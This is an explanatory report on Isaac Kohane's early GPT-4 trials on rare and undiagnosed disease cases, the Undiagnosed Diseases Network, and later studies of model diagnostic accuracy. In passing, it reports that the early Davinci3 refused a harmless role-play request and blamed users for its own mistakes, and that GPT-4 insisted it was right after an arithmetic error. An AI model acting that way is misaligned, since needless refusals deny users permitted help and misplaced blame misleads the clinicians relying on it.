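# Isaac Kohane on large language models for rare and undiagnosed disease diagnosis

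## Undiagnosed patients and Kohane's work with them

A rare disease is one that affects few people, but the threshold varies by country. *Machine Learning of Patient Characteristics to Predict Admission Outcomes*, a 2021 analysis, lists thresholds from 1 person in 1,250 in the United States to 1 in 10,000 in Australia. Researchers now know of more than 10,000 rare diseases, and as a group they are common. In *Can AI solve medical mysteries?*, a November 2023 Washington Post column, Venkataraman wrote that they affect about 30 million people in the United States, roughly one in eleven, and hundreds of millions worldwide.

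About 350 rare diseases account for more than 80 percent of rare-disease patients, and thousands of others account for the rest. Isaac Kohane, a computer scientist and pediatric endocrinologist (a specialist in children's hormone disorders) at Harvard Medical School, told Venkataraman that doctors are very good with common conditions but that there are "literally thousands of diseases that most clinicians will have never seen." Kohane has helped run a national research program for patients with unexplained illness. In autumn 2022 he became one of the few outsiders with early access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and he tried it on hard diagnostic cases.

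Doctors and patients use the term "diagnostic odyssey" for the years of visits, tests and wrong diagnoses before a rare disease is identified. Venkataraman's niece had floppy muscles and trouble sucking at birth, classic signs of the genetic disorder Prader-Willi syndrome. According to Advisory Board's *Have a medical mystery?* (2023), a summary of the column, none of her doctors recognized the signs, and she wasn't diagnosed until she was five. Brendon Paradis, profiled in the magazine Harvard Medicine (2025), went from specialist to specialist for 12 years while he lost his sight. In 2019, after his young son showed signs of the same illness, he learned that the cause was ROSAH syndrome, an inherited inflammatory disorder with fewer than 70 known patients. Some people wait decades for a diagnosis, Euan Ashley of Stanford University said in Stanford Medicine's *Hundreds of patients with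 undiagnosed diseases find answers* (2018).

The search for a diagnosis is expensive as well as slow. In *Effect of Genetic Diagnosis on Patients with Previously Undiagnosed Disease*, Splinter, Adams and colleagues (2018) added up the bills of 14 patients who received all their care in a single health system. Before these patients reached the research program, their care cost an average of $198,651. The program's own evaluation cost $15,116. Fourteen selected patients are too few to support a national estimate.

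### How the Undiagnosed Diseases Network works

Paradis's son got his answer after a referral to that program, the Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN). It grew out of a clinic that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, opened in 2008. The NIH turned the idea into a network of hospitals and laboratories in 2014.

Under the Undiagnosed Diseases Network's *Manual of Operations* (2026), a case starts when a patient, a parent or guardian, or a clinician applies online or on paper, with a letter from a doctor. Staff at one of the hospitals then gather the medical records. They establish what the illness consists of, which diagnoses earlier doctors considered, and on what evidence those doctors dropped them. Then they draw up their own list of possible diagnoses. The network's coordinating center already runs a language model (the manual gives GPT-4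 as an example) on secure computers to summarize the records, and the hospital's reviewers use the summary alongside the records.

The hospital next assigns the case to one of four tiers. In tier 1, it reviews only the records and sends the patient a letter that may recommend a test or a specialist, or suggest a diagnosis. Tier 2 adds telemedicine visits and remote testing, tier 3 adds a full on-site examination, and tier 4 adds laboratory research. Applicants usually hear back within 60 days after the last record arrives. They cannot appeal, but a hospital may review the case again if there is new medical information.

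Patients who go further see several specialists, who record each symptom and physical finding in a standard vocabulary so that computers can match one patient with another. In the network's first cohort, records averaged 26 of these terms.

The next step is to sequence the patient's DNA, which means reading the order of its chemical letters. A laboratory can sequence the whole genome or only the exome, the one or two percent that carries the instructions for making proteins. Either way, the laboratory finds many genetic variants, places where the patient's DNA differs from a reference copy, and nearly all of them are harmless. Analysts discard the variants that are common in healthy people, compare the patient with relatives, and look for genes whose known function fits the illness. They often end up with a handful of candidate genes, in which the patient carries a variant that might explain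 the disease, though nobody has shown that it does.

Narrowing a handful of candidates to one can take laboratory work. The network's researchers test suspect genes and variants in fruit flies, nematode worms or zebrafish. One patient had male sex characteristics but two X chromosomes, the usual female pattern. Sequencing found a variant in the gene NR5A1, and fly experiments confirmed that the variant changed what the gene does. Researchers later found it in other patients and described a new syndrome. Between May 2017 and June 2023, the animal laboratories received 179 genes, accepted 103 and obtained positive results for 54, according to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network's *Quarterly Report Spring 2026* (2026).

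Body chemistry can also show where to look in the DNA. In another case that Splinter and colleagues described, high levels of certain acids in the urine suggested that a particular enzyme was missing. The team rechecked its existing sequencing data and found a deletion in the gene for that enzyme.

A diagnosis does not always lead to treatment. Of the first 132 patients the network diagnosed, 28 received a recommendation to change therapy, and Splinter and colleagues could confirm a benefit in 8 of them. Many of the others benefited from an end to testing or from advice for the family about inheritance.

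### Who runs the network and who pays for it

The NIH funds the UDN, initially through its Common Fund, which supports new programs for a limited time. That commitment ran only through fiscal year 2022, according to NIH. Individual institutes now share the cost of the coordinating center, with the neurology institute contributing the most. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists about $21.1 million committed to the center by September 2025, under a grant that runs from April 2023 to March 2028. One of the grant's aims is to increase the number of patients the network can handle at least tenfold.

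The Undiagnosed Diseases Network's *About Us* page lists 23 clinical sites, of which 13 accept new cases from anyone, nine accept only internal referrals and one is closed. As of May 2026, the network had not decided whether central support for sequencing, which accounts for 78 percent of its diagnoses, would continue past March.

Six institutions, including Harvard Medical School, share the coordinating center. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network's *Manual of Operations* (2020) lists Kohane as one of the center's three principal investigators, and in spring 2023 he described himself as its principal investigator. NIH RePORTER's 2023 record of the current grant, *Diagnosing the Unknown for Care and Advancing Science (DUCAS)*, names him as the lead contact. Leadership can change during a grant, so the record is firm evidence of his role in 2023 but weaker evidence for late 2026.

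### The 34 percent and the 11 percent

In his spring 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Revolution in Medicine with Dr. Isaac Kohane*, Kohane said that after the right studies, including sequencing, the network works out the problem in "maybe about 34 percent" of cases. That rate covers only patients whom the network accepted and fully investigated. Splinter and colleagues reported nearly the same rate for the early years. Of 1,519 people referred, the network accepted 601. By the time of the count, 382 of them had completed their evaluation, and 132 of those (35 percent) had a diagnosis.

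Later diagnosis rates are somewhat lower. *Prevalence of Individuals With Multiple Diagnosed Genetic Diseases* reports that 766 of the 2,799 people evaluated by January 2024 had been diagnosed, or 27.4 percent. By the end of March 2026, the network had evaluated 3,204 people and diagnosed 1,017, which it reports as 31 percent. Three in ten is probably a better estimate of the rate than the earlier figure.

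That rate also does not apply to everyone with an unexplained illness, because the network prefers applicants in whom it expects to find something. *Characteristics of undiagnosed diseases network applicants* compared 151 rejected applications with 50 accepted ones and reported fewer objective findings and more symptoms such as pain and fatigue among the rejected.

The second figure comes from Venkataraman's column, where she wrote that as many as 11 percent of the patients referred to the network each year have diseases that expert reviewers can diagnose by looking closely at existing lab results and doctors' notes. This is a percentage of everyone referred, including patients the network never examines.

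The size of this group is uncertain. Splinter and colleagues also reported 11 percent for diagnoses made by clinical review alone, but that was 15 of 132 diagnoses. Those 15 are about 1 percent of the 1,519 people referred. The column may have applied a correct number to the wrong denominator, or it may have used a different count that includes people who got a likely diagnosis at the record review and went no further. A VUMC News report on a 2025 study of UDN patients gave 5.6 percent as the historical rate of diagnosis by clinical review. It seems safest to treat 11 percent as an upper limit.

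Even so, these are the patients whom a program that reads text could most clearly help. Their files already contain the evidence, but no one who knows the disease has read them. Venkataraman's niece was in much the same position. Her signs were visible, and any doctor who thought of the test could have ordered it.

The network's other results suggest that a lack of knowledge is often the obstacle in harder cases too. Of its first 132 diagnoses, 77 were recognized presentations of known syndromes, although many of those still required sequencing to find. Eleven patients who had been sequenced before they came were diagnosed by reanalyzing their old data, and some diagnoses depended on case reports that other doctors had published in the meantime. *Missed diagnoses*, a 2020 paper on cases the network solved, makes the similar point that sequencing is not always necessary or sufficient, and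 that careful attention to the patient's signs and symptoms still matters.

### Why a language model might help

A large language model is an AI system that is trained on a very large amount of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a passage, and after each attempt an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. Further training enables it to hold a conversation. Its ability to work on medical cases comes from patterns in the text, not from a programmed list of diseases and symptoms.

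Rare diseases seem well suited to large language models because much of the knowledge about them is scattered across thousands of articles that no doctor has time to read. Kohane described GPT-4 as exploiting "what we already know collectively but not individually." A doctor usually has to suspect a disease before looking it up, while a model can suggest possible diseases from a description of the patient.

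One worry is that the rarest diseases also have the least written about them. A condition with fewer than 70 known patients cannot have generated many articles. Kohane made a similar point about scientific theories, saying that GPT-4 could manage a certain amount on subjects people had discussed a great deal but was "a bit at a loss" on those they had not. In a spring 2023 talk at Harvard's Countway Library, he also pointed out that outsiders did not know which medical sources had been used to train it.

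### Kohane, Peter Lee and the book

Kohane took a doctorate in AI in the 1980s, when, he told the Countway audience, the famous professors around him said they were going to change everything. They didn't, and he went back to finish his training as a doctor. He later became the first chair of Harvard Medical School's Department of Biomedical Informatics, which applies computing to medicine, and still held the post when Boles interviewed him in October 2026 (Boles, 2026, *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans*). He also edits *NEJM AI*, an offshoot of the *New England Journal of Medicine* that he started to get AI tools tested to a clinical standard.

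Kohane got access to GPT-4 through Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had shown Lee an early version in 2022, under the code name Davinci3, and wanted to know what it would mean for healthcare. Lee decided he did not know enough medicine to judge. In October 2022, as Kohane recalled in *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (about Digital Health, 2026), he got a mysterious email from Lee promising that a phone call would be worth his while. Lee swore him to secrecy. At first Kohane wondered what Lee was up to, and he changed his mind only after using the model himself.

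The two men and the journalist Carey Goldberg then wrote a book about what they had seen, *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (2023). They state in it that Microsoft, OpenAI and Harvard Medical School had no editorial control, and that the three of them often shortened GPT-4's answers but never otherwise altered them. Lee was still an executive at Microsoft, which had a large stake in GPT-4, and he told the Countway audience that the authors had worried readers would take the book for a Microsoft sales pitch. That was part of the reason for bringing in Goldberg.

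Editorial independence concerns who could change the text, but the companies still chose the testers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes in the foreword that he and Microsoft's chief technology officer decided to give a small number of people early access. Other doctors could not try the same cases until OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by then the model had changed. Kohane said that April that he knew "for a fact" it was no longer the one he had worked with the previous October.

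By then he had given it hundreds of clinical scenarios, only a few of which appeared in the book. In interviews and talks he returned to two cases, a newborn with ambiguous genitalia and an undiagnosed patient with several candidate genes. The network had already linked one of those genes to the disease through experiments on fruit flies.

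## The two hard cases Kohane gave GPT-4

The first case came from Kohane's medical training, when staff called him to the nursery to see a newborn with ambiguous genitalia. The baby had a small phallus, a neutral word doctors use when they cannot yet say whether an organ is a penis or an enlarged clitoris. The phallus had an opening at its base, and nobody could feel any testes.

Kohane described these findings to the model and asked what it would do next. As he told The Cognitive Revolution, it went through the imaging and then the hormone tests, and he supplied each result. It finished with a molecular diagnosis, 11-hydroxylase deficiency, which named the faulty enzyme and not just the general type of disease. According to Harvard Medical School's *Machine healing*, he also asked about genetic causes, biochemical pathways and what to tell the parents.

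Kohane said he would be surprised if even one of 100 random doctors could do the same.

### Why a baby with ovaries can look like a boy

For the first weeks of pregnancy, male and female embryos have the same external parts: a small bud, a pair of folds below it and a pair of swellings on either side. In a male fetus, the testes then release male hormones, or androgens. By about the twelfth week, the bud has started to grow into a penis, the folds have closed to form the tube along its underside, and the swellings have joined to form the scrotum. Without androgens, the bud becomes the clitoris, and the folds and swellings stay apart and become the inner and outer labia.

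If a fetus with two X chromosomes gets enough androgens from a source other than testes, the clitoris swells and the inner labia fuse into what looks like the shaft of a penis. The show notes on Peter Attia MD, a physician's podcast site, give this explanation for Kohane's case. The baby had ovaries. Androgens do not control whether ovaries and a womb form, so the internal organs can be typically female while the external genitals look male.

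The nursery staff's findings also fit other explanations. A genetically male baby can have undescended testes and an opening at the base of the penis because the folds never closed. An ultrasound scan for a womb and a chromosome test help distinguish the possibilities. When doctors can feel neither testis, they quickly check for an adrenal disorder, because the most common one can kill a baby within weeks.

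### What the missing enzyme does

The adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, make the hormone cortisol from cholesterol in a series of steps, each of which needs an enzyme. Near the end, 21-hydroxylase turns a compound called 17-hydroxyprogesterone into 11-deoxycortisol, which 11-hydroxylase then turns into cortisol.

A baby who lacks either enzyme makes too little cortisol. The pituitary gland responds by releasing more of the hormone that stimulates the adrenals. The adrenals grow larger (the "hyperplasia" in congenital adrenal hyperplasia) and turn more cholesterol into cortisol precursors, but the missing enzyme still blocks a later step, so the precursors accumulate. The adrenals convert some of the surplus into androgens, which they can make without the missing enzyme. This begins before birth, early enough to alter the genitals of a female fetus.

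The two deficiencies affect salt differently. The adrenals also need 21-hydroxylase to make aldosterone, a hormone that causes the kidneys to retain salt. Many babies with 21-hydroxylase deficiency lose salt and water and can go into shock in their first weeks. In 11-hydroxylase deficiency, the compound 11-deoxycorticosterone builds up and acts much like aldosterone, so these children tend to retain salt and develop high blood pressure.

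| | 21-hydroxylase deficiency | 11-hydroxylase deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate of frequency | About 1 in 15,000 births | About 1 in 100,000 births |
| What builds up most | 17-hydroxyprogesterone | 11-deoxycortisol and 11-deoxycorticosterone |
| Salt and blood pressure | Often salt loss and low pressure | Salt retention, often high pressure |
| Faulty gene | CYP21A2 | CYP11B1 |

Business Insider's *The newest version of ChatGPT passed the US medical licensing exam* (2023) called congenital adrenal hyperplasia a "1 in 100,000 condition." That figure fits only the 11-hydroxylase form. Together, the forms that show at birth or in early childhood are at least six times as common.

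Doctors can easily mistake the rarer form for the more common one. A baby without 11-hydroxylase may also have raised 17-hydroxyprogesterone, because that compound is made earlier in the same blocked pathway, and high blood pressure often does not appear until later in childhood. A doctor who measures only 17-hydroxyprogesterone may therefore identify the wrong enzyme. Measuring 11-deoxycortisol or sequencing the genes distinguishes the two forms. The distinction affects treatment. Both groups need a replacement for cortisol, which also lowers androgens, but babies who lose salt also need extra salt and a substitute for aldosterone. These additional treatments could harm a child who already retains too much salt.

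Kohane's guess about 100 random doctors is plausible, because most doctors never see such a baby. Harvard Medical School's further suggestion that the case might have stymied even an experienced endocrinologist seems too strong. The work-up is a standard part of a pediatric endocrinologist's training, and most of the diagnosis is done once someone supplies a high 11-deoxycortisol result. Kohane himself wrote in the book, as Business Insider quotes him, that GPT-4 made the diagnosis "just as I would." He was astonished that a program with no special medical training could match a specialist, and had expected something like it about five years later. He was also anxious, because millions of families would soon have the same program and he could not see how anyone would certify that its advice was safe.

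### The argument with Davinci3

In his Countway Library talk, Kohane said that while discussing the newborn, the model, which was then still Davinci3, had given an answer he disagreed with. When he objected, it gave a rare reason why the answer might be right. Kohane accepted the reason but replied that his own hypothesis was more probable, and the model agreed. He did not tell the audience what the two explanations were.

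Both sides of such an argument can be reasonable, because an explanation can fit the findings better and still be less likely to be true. The two enzyme deficiencies illustrate this, though Kohane and the model may have disagreed about something else. Three million births include about 1.5 million girls, of whom, at the rates above, about 100 have 21-hydroxylase deficiency and 15 have the 11-hydroxylase form. Suppose a finding appears in 80 percent of girls with the rarer form and only 20 percent of girls with the more common one (these percentages are invented).

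| | Common form | Rare form | Chance that it is the rare form |
|---|---|---|---|
| All affected girls | 100 | 15 | 13% |
| Girls with the finding | 20 | 12 | 38% |
| Girls who also have a second, more specific finding | 1 | about 11 | 92% |

The finding is four times as likely in the rare form as in the common form, so it is real evidence for the rare form. But the common form started with so many more patients that it is still more likely, at 62 percent. The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by how much better one explanation predicts the finding, so 15 to 100 becomes 60 to 100. The last row adds a positive result on a test that is positive in 90 percent of the rare cases and 5 percent of the common ones, which makes the rare form the more likely one. So it can be worth testing for an explanation that is probably wrong, especially if the treatment would be different.

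GPT-4 may have agreed with Kohane because it weighed the base rates soundly, or because it tends to give way when a specialist presses his own view. Its reply doesn't show which. Kohane would have learned more by pressing a hypothesis he knew to be false.

By the time the book came out, Kohane missed arguing with Davinci3, the early version of GPT-4. He told the Countway audience that it had felt like "a real intellectual colleague," while the released GPT-4 was "a blander augmentation." Lee, speaking at the same event, attributed the change to alignment, the further training developers use to shape how a model behaves. The early version was more likely to disagree with users and scold them, and it sometimes told them they were wrong when it had made the mistake.

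As an example of the difference, Lee and colleagues describe how Lee asked Davinci3 in autumn 2022 to play Kohane in a conversation with Kohane's mother. It replied that this would be unfair to them both, and when it did play along, it included a firm disclaimer that this was only an experiment. GPT-4 later accepted a similar request, adding a reminder that it was not really Kohane.

Lee admitted to some nostalgia but thought the later behavior was safer for medicine. Some of the stubbornness remained. Lee warns in his chapter that GPT-4 usually responds as if it is right and the user is wrong, as it did when Kohane caught it in an arithmetic error. A doctor who wants a second opinion needs a model that disagrees when it has grounds to and gives way when it doesn't, and Kohane's regret and Lee's relief don't measure how well GPT-4 does this.

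### The gene that the laboratory had already found

The other case came from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. The patient's illness was not typical of any known genetic disease, and sequencing had found mutations in several genes. Kohane gave the model the list and asked which gene was responsible. The model ranked first the gene that researchers had already implicated through laboratory work, including a fruit-fly model of the mutation. Kohane said the list had five genes when he told the story to The Cognitive Revolution and ten when he told it at the Countway Library. He may have been describing two patients, or one whose details he remembered imprecisely.

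In a typical fruit-fly test, researchers disable the fly's own version of the gene and see what goes wrong. They then insert the normal human gene. If the fly recovers, the human gene can do the same job, and they repeat the experiment with the patient's variant. If the fly stays ill, the variant has damaged the gene. This is good evidence that the variant is harmful, but researchers still have to show that the harm explains the patient's symptoms.

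The gene case is a better test of GPT-4 than the newborn case in one respect. Textbooks explain how to trace ambiguous genitalia to an adrenal enzyme, and GPT-4 had very likely processed many worked examples of this during training. But Kohane said in spring 2023 that the laboratory result for the gene was still unpublished, so the model can't simply have repeated it from an article.

The model could still have reached its answer from published work, such as articles on what each gene does, which tissues use it and what happens to mice without it. The network's researchers draw on the same literature when they decide which gene to take to the fly laboratory. If that literature already favored one gene, the model and the researchers would agree for the same reason, and the model would not have discovered anything. Kohane's own claim was fairly modest. He called the result "not quite theory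 formation" but said it was at "the very hairy edge of what's known."

A ranking like this would be useful even if it only matched what experts conclude after long reading, because the animal laboratories turn down many of the genes they receive and someone has to choose among them. But one correct ranking is weak evidence that the model chooses well. Blind guessing would pick the right gene one time in five from the shorter list and one time in ten from the longer one. The model might also favor whichever gene has been written about most, which would sometimes be the right one. Kohane said he had also tried GPT-4 on unsolved cases from the network, but nobody knows the correct answers to those.

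### What two successes can show

Kohane already knew the answer to both cases, which probably affected what he typed. He reported the opening and the absent testes because an endocrinologist knows that they matter, and he had a result ready for each test the model proposed. An undiagnosed patient's file, by contrast, may run to hundreds of pages, most of them irrelevant, and may lack the decisive test because nobody thought to order it. Kohane acknowledged part of this when he said in the interview that "the more you know, the more you can get out of GPT." The newborn case therefore shows what Kohane and the model could do together, and a family doctor or a parent might have got much less from the same program.

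The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Kohane tried hundreds of scenarios and published a few, without saying how many the model got wrong. A program that solved one in ten of 300 hard cases would still supply 30 impressive stories. His scenarios also included billing codes, treatment decisions and questions that his friends had recently asked their doctors, so the number of real diagnostic puzzles among them is also unknown.

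GPT-4 can answer the same question differently each time, so an author could ask repeatedly and print the best reply. Lee and colleagues say they mostly used the first response. That limits their ability to choose among answers, but they could still choose among cases. The first response also doesn't show how often GPT-4 would reach 11-hydroxylase deficiency if asked repeatedly.

Still, one success is enough to show that something is possible. Kohane recalled on Peter Attia MD that few computer scientists had expected a model trained to predict text to converse like a specialist. After the newborn case, he could no longer doubt that it sometimes would. The case is good evidence of that capability, but it provides almost no information about how often a doctor could rely on it.

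Kohane responds to this kind of criticism by saying there was no other way to begin. Nobody had a theory that predicted what GPT-4 would do well, so experts had to test it on real examples from their own work to see where it failed. "Don't let other people tell you what it does," he advised in the Cognitive Revolution interview. He took the same approach to research, writing down the questions that come up at each stage of a study and trying them one after another. The model did wonderfully in some areas and was clearly not ready in others.

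He doubted that an ordinary clinical trial could evaluate GPT-4 more fully. A conversation that starts with a cough can lead to any area of medicine, so the trial would have to cover every disease. Results from Boston might not hold in a hospital with different patients, and the company keeps changing the model. These are serious obstacles to finding out whether GPT-4 makes patients in general healthier, but they matter much less for measuring how often a model can name an undiagnosed patient's disease. Researchers can measure that with records as they stood before the diagnosis, a fixed version of the model and a count that includes the failures. VUMC News' *AI tools could shorten ‘diagnostic odyssey’ for patients with rare diseases* (2025) describes a 2025 study that tried language models on the network's own patients.

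## Where Kohane expects the most benefit, and what tests on patients show

Kohane expects language models to help most with diseases that are described in print but that few doctors have seen. In *Episode 36* of the biotechnology podcast Few & Far Between (December 2023), he said their strength was "actually in the zebras," using medical slang for rare diagnoses.

Alan Beggs, who directs a rare-disease research center at Boston Children's Hospital, says that he and a colleague "can't possibly keep 8,000 different diseases in our heads" (OpenAI, *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children*, 2026).

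On the podcast, Kohane gave the example of a child who had trouble chewing and walking and whose headaches were getting worse. Repeated doctor visits and scans had produced no diagnosis. The mother typed the whole history into GPT-4, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which the lower end of the spinal cord is trapped. A neurosurgeon looked at the scans and agreed.

He also expected models to help less expert clinicians perform better. He thought that within four or five years, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who used them could be at least as good as primary care doctors. As a journal editor, he had seen manuscripts in which technicians recorded heart ultrasounds and a model interpreted them as well as an expert cardiologist. But reading a heart ultrasound is a much narrower task than diagnosing an unexplained illness, so these results are limited evidence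 of how well models would do with unexplained illnesses.

Kohane wants critics to compare the models with the care patients actually get. New faculty members in his department could not find a primary care practice in Boston that was taking patients. For someone in that position, a second opinion that is sometimes wrong may be much better than none. The argument is weaker for a patient who already has a good specialist, because a wrong suggestion can lead to more tests and worry.

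For the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, Kohane proposed using a model before the usual process so that staff could handle many more cases, with people still overseeing the results. He called the accuracy "pretty good" but gave no figures. He also worked with Matt Might, a computer scientist whose son was the first known patient with a rare genetic disorder, on a model that reads patients' records.

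### Diseases that nobody has described

In 2023, Kohane thought that models could recombine what people had written but did not form new theories, so they would not be able to identify a disease that nobody had described. His book with Lee and Goldberg considers four roles for medical AI: trial, trainee, partner and torchbearer. A torchbearer would lead doctors to knowledge they did not yet have, and GPT-4 was not ready for that role.

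Models can also do badly on diseases that doctors have described. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies, including one of MINT, a model given extra training on medical cases. On outside patients, MINT ranked the right disease first 47.6 percent of the time if that disease had appeared in the extra training, and 7.0 percent if it had not. A model that could look up reference material did better on the diseases missing from MINT's extra training, at 13.8 percent.

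However, recombining and theorizing overlap. A researcher can reach a new explanation by connecting published facts that nobody had connected before, and a model might do the same. In the study that Beggs took part in, the model analyzed the case of a patient with vitiligo, which causes patches of skin to lose their color. It linked the disease to a small deletion in the gene S1PR1 and proposed how the deletion could both reduce pigment and keep immune cells in the skin. OpenAI calls this a possible new mechanism that still needs laboratory work. If experiments confirm the mechanism, Kohane's limit was too strict.

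### Tests on the network's own patients

Kohane's two cases could not show how often a model succeeds. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 90 patients whom the network's Vanderbilt site diagnosed between 2016 and 2024. The median time from first symptoms to the end of the evaluation was 7.6 years.

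The researchers gave each model the clinical summary that the network uses at intake. They asked for a ranked list of specific genetic diseases, then a second list of other causes, with reasons and next steps for each. Two blinded physicians scored the lists against the final diagnosis, and a third settled disagreements.

GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, listed the exact diagnosis for 13.3 percent of the patients. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that a hospital can run on its own computers, did so for 10.0 percent. The historical rate for doctors who reviewed the clinical information was 5.6 percent. Counting lists that named the right condition but the wrong genetic subtype raised the models' rates to 23.3 and 16.7 percent.

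These percentages apply only to patients the network eventually diagnosed. It diagnoses about 31 percent of those it evaluates, so the expected success rate among all evaluated patients is much lower. The last column below assumes that the models would find no diagnosis for the other 69 percent.

| | Exact diagnoses per 1,000 patients who were eventually diagnosed | Exact diagnoses per 1,000 patients evaluated |
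|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 31 |
| Historical clinical review | 56 | 17 |

The comparison with doctors is biased toward the models, because a model succeeded if the right disease appeared anywhere on its list, while the doctors' figure counts diagnoses they actually made. Shyr and colleagues found that only GPT-4o's lead was statistically significant, and their test treated the doctors' 5.6 percent as exact. If that figure also came from about 90 patients, the difference is roughly 12 successes against 5, which could plausibly be chance. But GPT-4o took five seconds and cost three cents per patient, so even a small gain might be worthwhile if the wrong suggestions don't waste much of the doctors' time, which the study did not measure.

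*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes CaBot, a newer system that did better on similar material. Several of the team that built it worked in Kohane's department. CaBot gives a language model two similar published cases as examples and lets it search about 1.6 million medical abstracts before it answers. Most of the work concerns 7,102 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The revised paper used GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, for a separate, much smaller test on the network's patients.

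That test used 72 letters from clinicians referring patients to the network. CaBot named the specific diagnosis or gene for 46 of them, or 64 percent, and put the correct diagnosis first for 35. But the network had confirmed a diagnosis in only 26 of the 72 cases. For the rest, the genetic counselors who did the scoring compared CaBot's answer with the explanation that the network's reviewers had suggested from the records, and that explanation might be wrong.

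Some letters already mentioned the diagnosis, perhaps as something a doctor had suspected. For the 26 letters that did not, CaBot named the specific diagnosis or gene in 8, or 31 percent, and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 6. The 31 percent rate is the fairer estimate of what CaBot adds, though with so few letters the true rate could be from about 15 to 50 percent. It is still more than twice GPT-4o's rate in the Vanderbilt study. Better models and the literature search may both have helped, but the patients and the scoring also differed, so the comparison doesn't measure progress precisely.

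### A second look at unsolved cases

The patients in the Vanderbilt study already had diagnoses. In a harder test, researchers from OpenAI, Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital used OpenAI's o3 Deep Research to reexamine 376 cases that specialists had analyzed without finding a diagnosis. The study appeared in June 2026 in *NEJM AI*, the journal Kohane edits.

For each case, the team prepared a file with the patient's symptoms in standard terms and a filtered table of genetic variants. Most files included data from both parents. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and justify it. At least two researchers reviewed each candidate. They counted a diagnosis only when the evidence met the usual standard for a disease-causing variant, a certified laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had told the family.

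Eighteen cases, or 4.8 percent, passed all these steps. The rate varied with the kind of patient: 10 of 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions, 4 of 61 people with neuromuscular disease, 2 of 15 with early psychosis, and 2 of 200 children who had died suddenly. In seven of the 18 cases, someone elsewhere had already made the diagnosis, but it was missing from the team's record. That leaves 11 new diagnoses, or about 2.9 percent of all cases.

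One of the newly diagnosed patients was a woman named Kyra. When she was nine, her mother noticed at karate class that she could no longer get as low in her stances. By 13, she needed a wheelchair and a ventilator. A week before her 28th birthday, a genetic counselor called to say that a variant in the gene HSPB8 had caused her to have a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a muscle disease. It has no cure, but she told ABC News that "at the very least it's nice to have a name" (*AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty*, 2026).

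Another case shows what a model can add to ordinary filtering. A child with early psychosis also had heart, immune and developmental problems. The table listed no large deletion, but the model identified a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 as a possible sign that a piece of the chromosome was missing. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion.

This study is the best evidence that a model can help diagnose patients whom experts couldn't, because the diagnoses were new to the team and laboratories confirmed them. It doesn't show that only a language model could have found them. The study had no comparison group, and other studies in which people reanalyzed old sequencing data also report single-digit gains, since researchers keep linking new genes to diseases. The team also didn't count the false leads that reviewers had to reject. The model took six to ten minutes per case, according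 to ABC News, but the reviewers may have needed more time than that.

### Doctors with and without a model

A model can make the right diagnosis and still not help, because the doctor may ignore it. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial of RaDaR, a model they trained on 49,170 published cases and about 105,000 synthetic ones. They enrolled 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, and 76 finished.

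Each physician received five real cases from a Beijing hospital, cut off before the diagnosis or the decisive test. They answered first unaided and then again with help. For the second attempt, one group could search the internet but use no language model, and the other had the internet and RaDaR. Both groups got about one case in eight right unaided. With help, the internet-only group got 28.0 percent right and the RaDaR group got 49.4 percent. Both took just under four minutes per case.

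A gain of 21 percentage points is large, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the RaDaR group just had better doctors. The result supports Kohane's view that a model can bring collective knowledge to a doctor who lacks it. It is weaker evidence on whether weaker doctors catch up with better ones. Physicians with more than five years' experience and those with less both did better with RaDaR. The researchers found no significant difference in how much the two groups gained, but with 76 participants they could easily have missed one.

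RaDaR also made physicians more confident in their wrong answers. Physicians in the RaDaR group had high or very high confidence in 65.9 percent of their incorrect diagnoses, compared with 27.1 percent in the other group. A doctor who is confident in the wrong rare disease may stop looking for the right one. The trial used written cases, so it could not show whether this would happen with real patients, or whether the extra correct answers would improve their care.

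### Programs built for rare diseases

Some researchers argue that Exomiser, a program many diagnostic laboratories already use, is better than a language model. It compares a list of the patient's signs, written in standard terms, with the recorded signs of known diseases. If the laboratory has sequenced the patient's DNA, Exomiser also discards variants that are common or probably harmless, then ranks the remaining genes using both the signs and the variants.

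In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) compared Exomiser with seven language models on 5,213 cases covering 378 genetic diseases. Every program received the patient's signs but no genetic data. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5 percent of cases and among the first ten in 58.5 percent. For the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, the figures were 23.6 and 36.8 percent. The abstract of the journal version (April 2026) gives the same first-place figures. The team had started with GPT-4 in 2024, which ranked the right disease first in 19.2 percent of 5,267 published cases.

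The team includes developers of Exomiser, and the test suited their program because the models received lists of about 16 terms rather than the fuller account a doctor would write. When Chen and colleagues reduced the Beijing hospital's records to such terms, RaDaR's success rate fell from 67 to 35 percent. But the large number of cases and the automatic scoring make the study hard to dismiss, and Exomiser does far better with genetic data. It ranked the correct gene first in 82.6 percent of 4,877 patients whom a British sequencing project had diagnosed.

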